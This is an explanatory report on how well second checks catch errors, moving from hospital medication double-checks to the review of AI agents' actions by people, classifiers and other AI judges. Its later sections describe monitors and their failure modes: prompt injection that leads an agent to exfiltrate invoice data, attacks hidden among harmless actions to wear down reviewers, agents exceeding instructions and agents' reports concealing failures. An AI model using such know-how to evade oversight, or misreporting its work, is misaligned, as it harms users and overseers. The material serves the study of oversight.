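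Even perfect scanning can't catch an error that the codes don't show. When the nurse drew insulin and Lasix into the wrong syringes, both vials were correct, so they would have passed a scan just as they passed the second nurse's check. An unsuitable drug will also pass a scan that only compares codes if the doctor ordered it.

### Remedies with weak support

There is little evidence that ordering more training, adding another approver or reminding staff to be careful makes checkers catch many more errors on its own. Organisations often take these steps after a serious mistake.

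Training can improve detection when it closely matches the task. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers got better at finding knives in X-ray images with practice. Most of the improvement disappeared when the knives were a different size. In the flight simulator study described earlier, training about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not another.

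The evidence from hospitals is also mixed. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025) combined studies of measures against medication errors on adult wards. The measures varied in effect, and the reviewers suggest that using several together may work better. This is a reasonable choice for a hospital, although it makes it harder to learn which ones helped.

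A third approver should catch some errors, but fewer than the second. If each additional nurse catches 34% of the errors that earlier nurses missed, as the second nurse did in the 2026 trial, then of 100 errors the first nurse catches 66, the second about 12 and the third about eight. This estimate is probably optimistic, because errors that survive two checks tend to be the hardest to see, and people may try less hard when more of them share responsibility. The third nurse still takes as much time as the second. The experiments with groups of three described earlier compared them with individuals, so they don't show what the third person added to a pair. In the Revlon case, the third person held the same false belief as the other two.

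Reminders to be careful have the weakest support. White's reminder to think about the order didn't help nurses catch any unsuitable orders, and a displayed reminder to verify had no effect in the flight simulator. However, *Great expectations* (Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff, 2021) found that small differences in the initial instructions had a major effect on visual search when people received no feedback. This is probably because searchers rely on what they expect to find. Telling a checker that some errors will be hard to see may therefore help more than telling her to concentrate.

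### Fewer checks and a stronger first worker

ISMP argues that a few double-checks at the most dangerous points catch more errors than many spread everywhere. Chemotherapy doses, for example, depend on a patient's body surface area. A hospital might find that the prescriber calculates the area, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it and several pharmacists check it, but nobody verifies that the drug is due in this treatment cycle and on this day. Another check of the area would add almost nothing, while checking the cycle and day could catch errors that currently have no safeguard.

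Checking everything also spends most of the effort on minor errors. The UK protocol cites an estimate of 37 million administration errors a year in English hospitals, of which 7.5% cause moderate or severe harm, so even a check that caught all kinds of errors equally well would mostly find minor ones.

The time spent on a second check might achieve more if it went to the first worker. If a nurse makes an error in 3% of doses and a second check catches a third of these errors, 2% of doses still contain one. The first nurse could achieve the same result by making a third fewer errors, without occupying a colleague. More time may help, as it did in Panko's spreadsheet experiment. Students who had to keep looking found 63% of the errors, while those who could stop early found 52%. The extra time removed almost a quarter of the misses, about two thirds of what a second nurse achieved in the 2026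 trial.

Staff may resist such changes. ISMP reports that practitioners often think their own unit does exactly the right number of double-checks, whatever that number is. It recommends discussing the other safeguards with staff before removing a check.

Defenders of mandatory checks reply that a check may find nothing for years and still prevent a catastrophe. They are right that a low yield alone doesn't justify dropping a check. If a potentially fatal error gets past the first nurse once in 100,000 doses, a ward that double-checks 10,000 doses has about a 90% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that such errors are rarer than one in 100,000, a hospital would need about 300,000 checks without finding one, even if its checkers never missed any. That would take about eight months at the Sydney hospital's rate.

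However, people are worst at finding rare errors, which are the ones such a check exists to catch. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, the study behind the smartphone game described earlier, Mitroff and Biggs found that each tenfold drop in an item's frequency reduced the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A possible catastrophe therefore justifies a safeguard, but not necessarily a second person. A computer that blocks any dose above a fixed limit works as well on the millionth dose as on the first. Where only a person can recognise the error, seeded errors could show whether the check still works.

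A cost comparison can show what the reply is worth. Consider a hospital that gives 100,000 doses a year, with these assumptions:

- Without a scanner or a second nurse, 100 doses a year would contain a serious error.
- A second check costs 5.90 Australian dollars, the cost of the second nurse's 6.4 minutes in the Sydney study.
- A second nurse catches a third of the serious errors that reach her.
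- Scanning prevents or catches 40% of serious errors and costs 200,000 dollars a year.
- After scanning, half of the remaining serious errors are in the riskiest 10% of doses.

The cost of scanning is only illustrative, and the comparison assumes that scanning takes the first nurse no extra time. This assumption is plausible because studies summarised in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* suggest that time spent on medication can stay the same or fall.

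| Policy | Yearly cost | Serious errors stopped | Cost per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second nurse for every dose | $590,000 | 33 | $17,700 |
| Scanner, and second nurse for the riskiest 10% | $259,000 | 50 | $5,200 |
| Scanner, and second nurse for every dose | $790,000 | 60 | $13,200 |

The selective policy stops more errors than having a second nurse check every dose, and it costs less than half as much. If scanning cost $531,000 a year, the two policies would cost the same, but the selective one would still stop more errors. It would also stop more even if the second nurse caught none of the errors the scanner missed, because scanning alone stops 40.

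Extending the second check to the other 90,000 doses would stop another ten serious errors for 531,000 dollars, or about 53,000 dollars each. If one in ten of those errors would have killed a patient, each death prevented would cost about 531,000 dollars, which could well be worth it. If only one in 1,000 would have been fatal, each would cost about 53 million dollars, and the nurses would almost certainly save more lives by spending their time elsewhere.

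## How often people catch harmful actions by AI agents

In the largest experiment on how well people check the actions of AI agents, participants stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. In two smaller experiments, where harmful actions were much more common, participants with ordinary prompts stopped roughly half.

### Three points at which people review an agent

A user can review an agent's work before it starts, while it runs or after it finishes. If the agent is clearing out a company's old files, the user might approve a list of folders to delete, answer a permission prompt before each deletion, or look through the remaining folders afterwards. Reviewing finished work suits a report or code that nobody has used yet. For a deletion or a payment, a review afterwards is too late to prevent the error and is closer to reconciliation than to a second check.

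Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found permission prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. Sixteen of the 21 let users set limits in advance, such as which folders an agent may open. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they had little control over.

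In practice, people mix these methods. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set limits beforehand, followed the agent's work or reviewed the result, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Approving fewer steps therefore doesn't necessarily mean paying less attention.

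### What an approval rate can't show

Claude Code, an AI agent made by the company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. Its users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. Many users may well click without reading, as Anthropic infers from the high rate, but the rate can't establish this, because even the best reviewer approves nearly everything if harmful actions are rare.

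Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful:

| Reviewer | Actions approved | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only the harmful action | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0% |
| Stops the harmful action and 29 harmless ones | 97% | 100% |
| Rejects 30 actions at random | 97% | 3% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate as Claude Code's users, but one catches every harmful action and the other catches almost none. Like yield, the approval rate doesn't measure what share of harmful actions reviewers catch.

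Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible because plans come up less often and are easier to read than commands. But a plan also contains more to object to. If each plan had 16 steps and users objected to each step 3% of the time, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading any step more carefully than a permission prompt. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

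Many permission prompts never appear because users have turned them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Better reviewers would not fix this problem, because the review is skipped.

Both problems appear in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A user who reads only the prompt can't see that code, just as the nurse who checked the insulin label couldn't see what was in the syringe. Incident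 reports leave out the actions that users stopped, so these counts don't give a detection rate either.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous commands by planting them in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

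The company then compared the testers with auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier, a separate AI model, decides whether to block an action. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

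| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had served as a second check on the classifier, they would have caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. Together, the two would have caught 89.6% of all the commands, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been statistically independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

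Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habitual checking would explain this drop, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, some of the drop may come from differences between testers rather than from how long they had been working. English mammogram readers showed no such decline, but they were specialists looking for one thing.

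The sample is large enough that the true rate for people like these testers in this setting is probably between 12% and 16%. We can be much less sure that programmers at work would do equally badly. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and Anthropic mentions no reward for catching a dangerous command. A sensible person might approve a destructive command in a disposable environment that she would refuse on her own computer. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful.

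Whether the testers could understand the commands also matters, because someone who rarely uses shell commands may look closely at one and still not see the danger. The testers are described as professional testers in the article, but as "paid developers" in a chart caption reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

The experiment also has no published count of false alarms, which a detection rate doesn't include. A separate test measured false alarms for the classifier, but there is no such figure for the testers.

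Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since customers who trust the classifier can leave the agent running for hours. It published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on most plans, where it also claimed that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more packages of code changes. This is a good reason for someone else to replicate the experiment, but the gap between people and the classifier is too large for modest biases to explain. Even if programmers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

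Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers rely on) themselves. That advice makes sense only if people do much better when they review a few important changes than when they answer dozens of prompts. This may well be true, but the experiment didn't test it.

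Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic had an AI model grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would lower that mode's percentage even if it were no safer.

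### Smaller studies of permission prompts

Independent researchers have found higher detection rates when harmful actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and about 6% of the actions that the task required.

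That result depends on what counts as an error. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. If the airport call were not counted as an error, the detection rate would be 68%.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests by an agent, half of them malicious. The 20 who saw an ordinary prompt blocked 45% of the malicious requests. Many of the dangers were not visible in the request itself. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send that file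 to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives no reason to refuse.

Another 20 volunteers saw the user's original instruction, the history of the file and a statement of what the action would do. They blocked 76% of the malicious requests but rejected 14% of the legitimate ones, up from 8% with the ordinary prompt. The researchers estimate that most of the improvement came from showing the relevant facts, rather than from arranging them well.

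| Experiment | Harmful actions | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 6% |

The rare-target effect may explain much of the gap between these experiments. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently. But the experiments also differed in their participants, actions and prompt wording, and none varied only how common harmful actions were. If an agent rarely does anything harmful, reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of its harmful actions than the two higher rates suggest.

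People do even worse when nobody asks them to approve anything. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants work on tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that the agent was deceiving them, and 2.7% identified the attack correctly.

### How the classifier works

Anthropic explained in March 2026 that the classifier in Claude Code skips actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. It also skips edits inside the project folder, because programmers can usually undo them. It judges all other actions, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first stage quickly decides whether to allow or flag an action, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage works through the same information step by step, which removes most of the false alarms.

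The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of its actions, such as the text of a web page it has opened. Anthropic removes the reasoning so that a persuasive justification can't influence the decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. Removing the reasoning is like forbidding the first nurse to explain a dose to the second before the check. In the company's tests, adding the missing text made the classifier worse at catching actions that users had not authorised.

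A drawback of the restriction is that if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels a specific job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

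| Test, March 2026 | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode far less disruptive, but it lets through harmful actions that the first stage would have blocked. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so, like incident reports, they leave out anything nobody noticed.

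In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When harmful actions are rare, most blocks are still false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, a classifier with these error rates would correctly block 83 actions and wrongly block about 400. Those wrong blocks are much less disruptive than prompting a person 100,000 times, especially since the agent can often continue in another way.

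*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside stress test, found a much higher miss rate than the company's 17%. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, which led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions. Among the 160 actions that its classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones. The researchers attribute the difference from the company's result to the different tasks and do not regard the two results as contradictory.

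Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Across all these tests, the share of harmful actions caught ranges from 19% to 94%. A classifier's detection rate therefore depends on the kind of error as much as a nurse's or pharmacist's does. The 89% from the August experiment applies to commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

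Another result in the August announcement provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode off, on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

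### Reviewing an agent's finished work

People who inspect finished work often read the agent's account of what it did, and a plausible account can lead them to accept a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. It gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

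In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. But an agent can choose reasonable steps and still make mistakes in carrying them out.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence for each. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

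| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages fit only one set of counts, in which participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the old display. The new display also made people more confident in the errors they missed. With so few participants, even the time saved could be due to chance.

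One likely reason for the added confidence is that the display relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark next to that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have reassured people.

Programmers in a later experiment were also confident about errors they had missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect, which the tests did not reveal, in the other two. The instructions warned that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

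Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had simply accepted the code:

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a recorded result | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
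| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without this kind of targeted check. The most common failure was to do some checking but not check the right thing. Many people reran an example they already had or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

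Requiring reviewers to do something before they approve would have changed little here, since they already did so in 92% of the tasks. Programming knowledge seems to have mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no noticeable difference.

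Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different overall rate. All the tasks were short, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

Results improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had learned which of their first three solutions were wrong. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they were better at interpreting the evidence. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

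A visible failure seems to have had a much shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had failed the tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a reliable agent's visible failures will be too rare to keep its users checking closely.

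## Which lessons carry over from checking people to checking agents

Evidence about nurses, auditors and mammogram readers is useful for AI agents only if reviewing an agent resembles checking a colleague. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Approving an agent's action is a second check.
2. The causes of missed errors in other second checks are also present in agent review.
3. Developers and employers can build the features that raised detection elsewhere into agent review.

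An organisation should therefore judge human review by its measured detection rate, not by the presence of a reviewer. For example, a company deciding whether to let an agent send payments would ask what share of wrong payments its approvers stop. If nobody knew, it would treat the approvers as an unproven safeguard.

A company would need to test how much its reviewers catch even if the premises were false. If reviewing agents were nothing like checking a colleague, the figures from hospitals and banks would be useless, and testing would be the only way to find out. The premises matter for predicting the test's result and for improving it.

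### Is approving an action a second check?

A permission prompt fits the definition, because the user can stop the action before it runs. Most second checks are comparisons, such as a nurse checking a label against a prescription. But a user who sees a command usually has no correct version to compare it with, so she has to judge whether it makes sense. Pfeiffer and colleagues would call this a plausibility review. In White's chemotherapy simulation, nurses caught none of the orders that required this kind of judgement.

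The reviewer may also have less information or expertise than the agent. Two nurses have similar training and can look at the same vial. An agent may have read dozens of files that its user has never opened, and the user may not understand shell commands. But the user knows what she wanted, which the agent has to infer from her instructions.

An agent's user has a stake in the work she approves. Under dual control, an employee can't approve a payment he entered himself, but an agent's user sets the task, wants it finished and approves the steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends separating these roles, so that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it. A company could do this for payments, but a programmer working alone has nobody else to approve the agent's steps.

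### When reviewers disagree about what is risky

Calculating a detection rate requires agreement on what counts as an error. A drug dose can usually be checked against the medication order, but whether an agent's action is an error often depends on how much risk a person accepts.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compared three reviewers' judgements of 125 actions by coding agents. Each reviewer labelled every action as safe, as needing approval or as one to block. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how much more often reviewers agree than they would by chance:

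Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. For example, if pairs of reviewers agreed on 71% of actions and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa would be (0.71 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or 0.52. Researchers usually call this moderate agreement.

However, Turan had a language model play all three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, so some disagreement was built in. He also chose mostly difficult actions, including 54 that were ambiguous and 23 that were disguised or hostile. The figure of 0.52 is therefore a poor guide to how often human reviewers would disagree about an ordinary day's work.

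The results illustrate how much a detection rate can depend on the standard. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and objected to the other 38, while the cautious reviewer labelled 45 safe and objected to 80. A person who stopped exactly the 38 actions the pragmatic reviewer objected to would have a detection rate of 100% by the pragmatic standard, but at most 48% (38 ÷ 80) by the cautious one.

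An organisation can avoid most of this dispute by measuring detection only for clear cases, such as an agent sending customer records to a stranger. But the result won't apply to contested actions, where the user's wishes may be the only standard.

### Which causes of missed errors remain

Deference to senior colleagues mostly disappears when people check agents, because a user doesn't have to worry about annoying an agent or losing its goodwill. But an employer can still discourage objections by rewarding output, which is why Mitchell and colleagues advise removing productivity targets that penalise careful review.

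Habitual checking and the rare-target effect probably remain when people check agents, and the volume of work is much larger. According to Anthropic, programmers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. In Sydney, a second nurse spent 6.4 minutes on each check. At that rate, reviewing 500 actions would take 53 hours. Many users have reduced the number of prompts instead. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command.

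Systems with several agents add to the volume of work to review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that such systems can overload human oversight faster than people can step in.

Turan used a simulation to test whether too many prompts could make a system less safe. In one version, the reviewer caught every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, then her catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further review until it reached 20%. When the software sent her every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent her only the 64% that looked riskiest, 42% got through.

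This result follows from the assumed decline, which Turan did not measure in people. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start, so it is unrealistic to assume that a fresh reviewer is perfect. The simulation is a good reason to test whether fewer prompts lead to better reviews, but its percentages are not a basis for choosing how many prompts to show.

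An agent's explanation can prime the reviewer, just as a nurse can prime a second nurse by announcing that a syringe contains five units of insulin. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. They also cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. An agent's account may be less reliable than a colleague's, since agents' reports sometimes conceal failures.

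People reviewing agents also have to catch deliberate attacks, which are rare in medicine. An agent may be following instructions that an attacker hid in a document, and the attacker can make the harmful action look routine or place it among harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, when the software asked for approval of nearly every action, a harmful action that followed 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. When it asked about only a quarter of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless ones. These figures depend on the same assumed decline.

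Mitchell and colleagues add that people who supervise agents may gradually lose the skills they need to do it. A nurse who checks other nurses' drugs also prepares drugs herself, but a programmer whose agent writes all the code gets less practice and would be less able to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The evidence that it happens with AI agents is so far mostly users' own accounts and studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents did about as well as others, but the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone over time.

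Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a plan with many steps. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. It is too early to know who is right. If users do adapt, repeated tests will show their detection rate rising, which is a reason to keep measuring it.

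### Which remedies carry over

Most of the evidence for the design features ranked earlier comes from simulations with nurses or students, and none of it involved an AI agent. A method that helps a student find letters on a screen may not help a programmer recognise a dangerous command.

Two experiments with agents tested whether better information helps reviewers. In one, volunteers blocked many more malicious requests when they saw the original instruction and the file's history. In the other, the new display for the web-browsing agent did not help people catch more wrong answers. The results may differ by chance, or because the display relied on the agent's own account, whereas a file's history can reveal a problem the agent has not reported.

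Blinding carries over only to some kinds of review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest people record their own decision before seeing the agent's. A manager can do this when an agent recommends a job candidate, but nobody can form an opinion about a shell command without seeing it. The software could still hide the agent's justification until the user has judged the command, much as Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from its classifier.

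Planting errors is easier with agents than in hospitals or banks. Software can show reviewers a fake request and prevent it from running, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Mitchell and colleagues call such tests canaries and propose giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. They also suggest canaries for the agent, such as asking it to summarise a deleted file to see whether it admits that it can't.

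A reviewer's detection rate can be measured quickly because she checks so many actions. If 2% of the 500 actions she reviews each day are fake, she will see 100 fakes in ten working days, while the bank employee in the earlier example would need about 14 weeks to see that many. If she catches 60 of the 100, her true detection rate for this kind of error is probably between 50% and 70%.

Planting errors makes them more common, and people catch more errors when errors are common, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. If one real action in 1,000 is harmful, for example, adding 2% fakes raises the share of harmful-looking actions about twentyfold. The laboratory experiments also suggest that reviewers will get better only at noticing the kinds of error that the company plants. Mitchell and colleagues, who propose canaries but don't test them, warn that such tests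 are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the scores for other purposes.

### What the measured rate changes

Suppose that an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A person who reviews all 500 and catches 5% of the harmful ones stops one every two days. Now suppose that a filter examines the actions first and passes on 80% of the harmful ones to the same person. Because she has fewer actions to read, she catches 60% of these. The share of harmful actions stopped is:

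0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

If the filter also sends her 5% of the 490 harmless actions, she sees about 33 actions a day, and a quarter of them are harmful. Reviewing all 500 actions at ten seconds each would take her 83 minutes. In the same time, she could spend two and a half minutes on each of the 33.

| Procedure | Actions a person reviews | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that get through |
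|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 500 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| A filter selects, then a person decides | 33 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| The filter blocks everything it selects | 0 | 8 | 2 |

A company that counted only whether a person was present would prefer the first procedure, which stops the fewest harmful actions.

The benefit of putting a filter before the reviewer depends mainly on how much her catch rate rises. If she still caught only 5% of the harmful actions she saw, she and the filter together would stop 4% of all harmful actions, slightly fewer than if she reviewed everything. If she caught 60%, even a filter that sent her only one in ten harmful actions would slightly raise the share stopped, from 5% to 6%. A rate of 60% is plausible, since people in the two smaller experiments on permission prompts caught 45% to 76% of harmful actions when such actions were common.

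The person in the second procedure never sees the two harmful actions that the filter missed. She helps by releasing harmless actions that the filter wrongly selected, but she also releases about three harmful ones a day by mistake. Blocking everything the filter selects would stop those three as well, but the agent would have to find another way to do 25 harmless actions. This would be sensible where a harmful action could destroy a company's data, but a nuisance where the worst result is a badly named file.

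### A second AI as the checker

A company could also have a second AI check the first one's work. Unlike a person, it could read the whole record of a long task, which often contains evidence of the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. The error typically arose about a fifth of the way through the run, long before its effects were visible.

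Wang and colleagues conclude that independent AI judges that read this unused evidence could detect most of the failures. That is an upper limit, because a judge may overlook evidence it has. In addition, an AI model did the analysis, and it examined only failed runs, where contradictions are easier to recognise with hindsight. Something raised an alarm in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error, so an AI judge also needs the power to stop the agent it is checking.

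The main objection is that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

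A model that checks another model's answers tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. One judge marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from a rival, although the rival scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

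Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. A correlation of 0 means that errors are statistically independent, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same cases.

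For two models that each make errors in 8% of cases, a correlation of 0.56 implies:

Chance that both are wrong = 0.08² + (0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 0.048

The second model is therefore also wrong in 60% of the cases in which the first is wrong, so it would correct about 40% of the first model's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the trusted answers, which would make all accurate models look wrong at once.

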